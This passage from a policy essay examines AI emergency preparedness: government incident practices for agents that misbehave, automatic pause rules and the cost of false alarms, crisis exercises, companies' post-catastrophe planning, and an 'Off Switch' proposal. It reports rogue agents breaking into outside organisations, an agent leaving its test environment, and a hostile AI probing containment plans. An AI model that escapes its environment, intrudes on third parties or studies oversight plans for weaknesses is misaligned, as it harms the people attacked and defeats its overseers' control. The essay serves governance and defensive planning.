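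The paper leaves out how people would detect an incident and verify what it was. That is a reasonable way to limit its scope, but people would have to do both before they could choose between the two sets of measures.

Gruetzemacher also expects good preparation to deter a hostile AI system by making it less sure of winning. This assumes that the system weighs its chances and knows about the preparations. Such a system could also study the plans for weaknesses, so governments would have to choose between sharing the plans with other organisations and hiding them from an adversary.

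### The American practices

A government has issued only one of the four, the ten practices that NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 16 October 2026. The practices apply mainly to companies training or testing agents on long tasks with little supervision. The National Law Review describes them in detail. The agencies recommend that companies automatically shut down an agent that misbehaves, pause similar agents, and keep its model files and logs for investigators. They also recommend that both people and models from a different family check the main facts.

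The recommendations about restarting are the most demanding. Before running the agents again, a company should replay the incident to see whether its new controls would have caught it, and record what risk it still accepts. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, a company should resume only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) This advice would have been useful in early July, when OpenAI rebuilt a damaged system and resumed testing without understanding the cause. But the leaders who decide whether to accept the risk also lose money while the agents are idle.

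The practices give nobody outside the company the power to order a halt. Companies must obey existing reporting laws, but they can ignore everything else in the practices. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If a court used them that way, the voluntary practices would gain some force, but only after the harm had occurred.

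An executive at the security company Mitiga complains in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the document neglects the organisations that agents break into. By his count, about half of the incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one. He sells security services, and the agencies do tell companies to notify those affected and share timelines with them. But he is right that the document contains little guidance for a hospital or government office on what to do when somebody else's agent breaks into its systems.

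### Automatic rules, defaults and drafts

Whether people stick to an advance decision depends a lot on what happens if nobody acts. An automatic rule takes effect without anyone's consent, and a default takes effect unless someone stops it. A draft treaty has no effect until governments adopt it, and they are free not to.

Stock exchanges provide some evidence about automatic rules. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the market falls 7% in a day, and this happened four times in March 2020. No official had to decide to stop trading, so none could hesitate. China introduced a similar rule on 4 January 2016. It halted trading that day and again on 7 January, and many investors seem to have rushed to sell before the next halt. The regulator dropped the rule that evening. So officials can abandon even an automatic rule, and people who know about it may change their behaviour in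 ways that cause the emergency.

OpenAI's monitoring system alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). This default is meant to make confused or undecided staff pause the agent, whereas in most organisations they would probably let it run. OpenAI says that its present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is its own estimate for an incident it has already studied, and the next one may look different. Anthropic has concentrated more on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage at all, which is sensible because a rule like OpenAI's takes effect only if the monitor raises an alert.

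International rules are usually weaker than either of these. The International Health Regulations, which Mengesha cites as a model for raising alarms on time, existed long before Covid-19 and bound nearly every country. In January 2020, WHO, acting under the regulations, advised against travel restrictions, but most governments imposed them anyway.

### The cost of false alarms

An automatic trigger will sometimes go off when nothing is wrong. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a month, of which ten are dangerous. Its monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags one in a thousand harmless tasks. Staff would receive about 1,009 alerts a month, and fewer than 1% would be real. If each alert took half an hour to check, the work would occupy about three full-time employees, which a large AI company can easily afford.

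Whether to act on such an alert depends on the cost of being wrong. If F is the cost of a needless halt and H is the harm that a justified halt prevents, acting is worthwhile when

probability that the danger is real > F ÷ (F + H).

Suppose a rogue agent would do 1,000 units of harm. If pausing a harmless agent would do 1 unit, a 0.1% probability that the agent is rogue is enough to justify a pause, so the company should pause at every alert it cannot quickly dismiss. If the only way to stop the agent is to cut off a region's electricity, and doing so over a false alarm would do 1,000 units of harm, officials should require a probability of at least 50%. An automatic pause for a single agent therefore makes sense even with a poor monitor, but an automatic power cut would need a far better monitor than anyone has.

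Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to loosen standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

Governments could avoid most false alarms by using actual harm as the trigger. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* reports that California's law on advanced AI defines catastrophic risk as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The law uses this definition for transparency rules and does not order a shutdown. As a trigger for emergency action, it would be clear and hard to dispute, but by the time investigators had counted the injured and linked them to an AI system, the incident might be past the critical threshold. A trigger based on early signs, such as an agent leaving its test environment, would go off in time but also much more often.

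### AI crisis exercises

Exercises are the usual way to test a plan before it is needed. CISA began a series of AI exercises in 2024. SecurityWeek reports that at the first, more than 50 experts from government and industry met at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia, to work through an attack on an AI system, compare their procedures and see what information they could share. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, a second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Testing a draft with the people who will have to use it helps guard against fantasy documents. But the exercises treated AI mostly as a target for outside attackers, while the incidents of 2026 began with the agents themselves.

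In Robot Insurgency, a scenario from the research institute RAND, participants played senior US officials advising the president after damaging cyberattacks whose source nobody could identify at first. The response they wanted depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign state, criminals or an AI system acting on its own, so much of their effort went into identifying the attacker. RAND concluded that the government should prepare its technical analysis and response plans well before such an attack.

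Intelligence Rising covers years, whereas Robot Insurgency covers the first hours. Players act as governments and AI companies that compete to build more powerful systems and deal with the consequences. The organisers, who include Gruetzemacher, reviewed 43 games played over four years. Racing between players tended to increase the danger, and good endings nearly always required rivals to cooperate. Players reached international agreements, but these often came under strain, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

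As with IST's simulations, the designers choose how dangerous the AI is, so the finding about racing may partly reflect the rules of the game. Players also know that nobody will die and that they won't have to explain themselves to voters or shareholders. Organisers rarely have a comparison group that plays the same scenario without the plan being tested. They could fix this cheaply by running one scenario many times, giving the plan to half the groups, and comparing how often groups with and without it contain the threat.

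### Companies' plans for the day after

AI companies hold exercises too, and some focus more on politics than on containment. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report from October, describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies privately planning for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it runs preparedness exercises and does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

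According to the report, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives believe that no regulation can pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after the first disaster. In Kingdon's terms, they are putting their proposals into the policy stream and waiting for a policy window to open. Their rivals have the same idea. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) had already reported in August that technology leaders were sending Washington many competing blueprints, which differ partly over whether the government could slow AI development in an emergency.

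This supports Chatham House's prediction that people who arrive unprepared will have policy imposed on them. It also suggests that companies will be the prepared ones, because they have the money, the technical knowledge and the records of what their systems did. A frightened legislator with a week to write a law may have few other people to ask. The companies' advice may be good, since they understand the systems best, but they have an obvious interest in laws that leave their business intact, and voters would struggle to tell which parts of the advice served the public.

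Opponents argued instead that Washington should act before a catastrophe. Common Dreams' *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari's reply that "it shouldn't take a catastrophe for Washington to regulate AI companies". Senator Bernie Sanders called for Congress to pause advanced AI development immediately. Since opponents also have proposals ready, the companies' proposals would not be the only ones available after a catastrophe.

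A law written that week could easily have targeted the wrong problem, as two reports of the same hack show. Axios mentioned a hacker who had allegedly used AI tools to steal customer data from South Korean banks. Digital Trends, retelling the report, wrote that "rogue AI agents" had reportedly hit the banks. Readers of the second version might want laws against AI systems that escape control, but those laws would not have addressed a person using AI tools to steal data.

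### Who controls the trigger

Companies could also influence the emergency rules. Chatham House wants national AI safety institutes to become the technical authorities in a crisis, partly because the institutes have agreements that let them examine companies' models. But an institute that depends on a company's cooperation may hesitate to declare an emergency at that company. The US practices were also shaped by the organisations that work on agents. MeriTalk reports that NIST planned an expert group of organisations that develop and evaluate advanced agents, and members of that group gave feedback on the practices. The guidance would probably have been worse without them, since few others have run such agents.

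The opposite danger is a government that uses the trigger for its own purposes. It could use a power to restrict an AI company during an emergency to silence a service that the ruling party dislikes, and a vague trigger makes this easier. Precise conditions and quick review by a court would help, as would having one body decide whether the conditions are met and another decide what to do. Rossiter wanted a similar division for emergency powers in general. Dividing the decision takes time, though a body that has rehearsed its part may need only an hour.

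### Events that no plan foresaw

Even an honest authority with a well-tested plan may face something the plan does not cover. Mengesha recommends robust decision making, in which planners test a policy against hundreds of possible futures and keep the measures that do reasonably well in most of them, so they don't have to agree on a forecast. The method favours general measures, such as safe copies of the logs, a telephone line that does not depend on the internet, and a known official who can answer it at night. But planners have to describe those futures and may leave out the one that happens.

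*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that countries build an "Off Switch" and leave governments to agree later on whether and when to use it. The Off Switch would be the technical, legal and institutional ability to halt dangerous AI work everywhere, including ways to monitor the specialised chips it needs. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks advanced AI will probably cause human extinction if development continues as it is. People who disagree about the danger could still support having the ability to halt the work.

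The comparison with a sprinkler is slightly too favourable, because an Off Switch can give those who control it power over others. In this scenario, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a harmful political order becoming permanent as medium and the other main risks as low. Their open research questions include what a suitable emergency response plan would be. An Off Switch would make a halt faster to carry out, and it would work for dangers that nobody had predicted. But during the emergency, several governments would still have to establish the facts and agree to use it.
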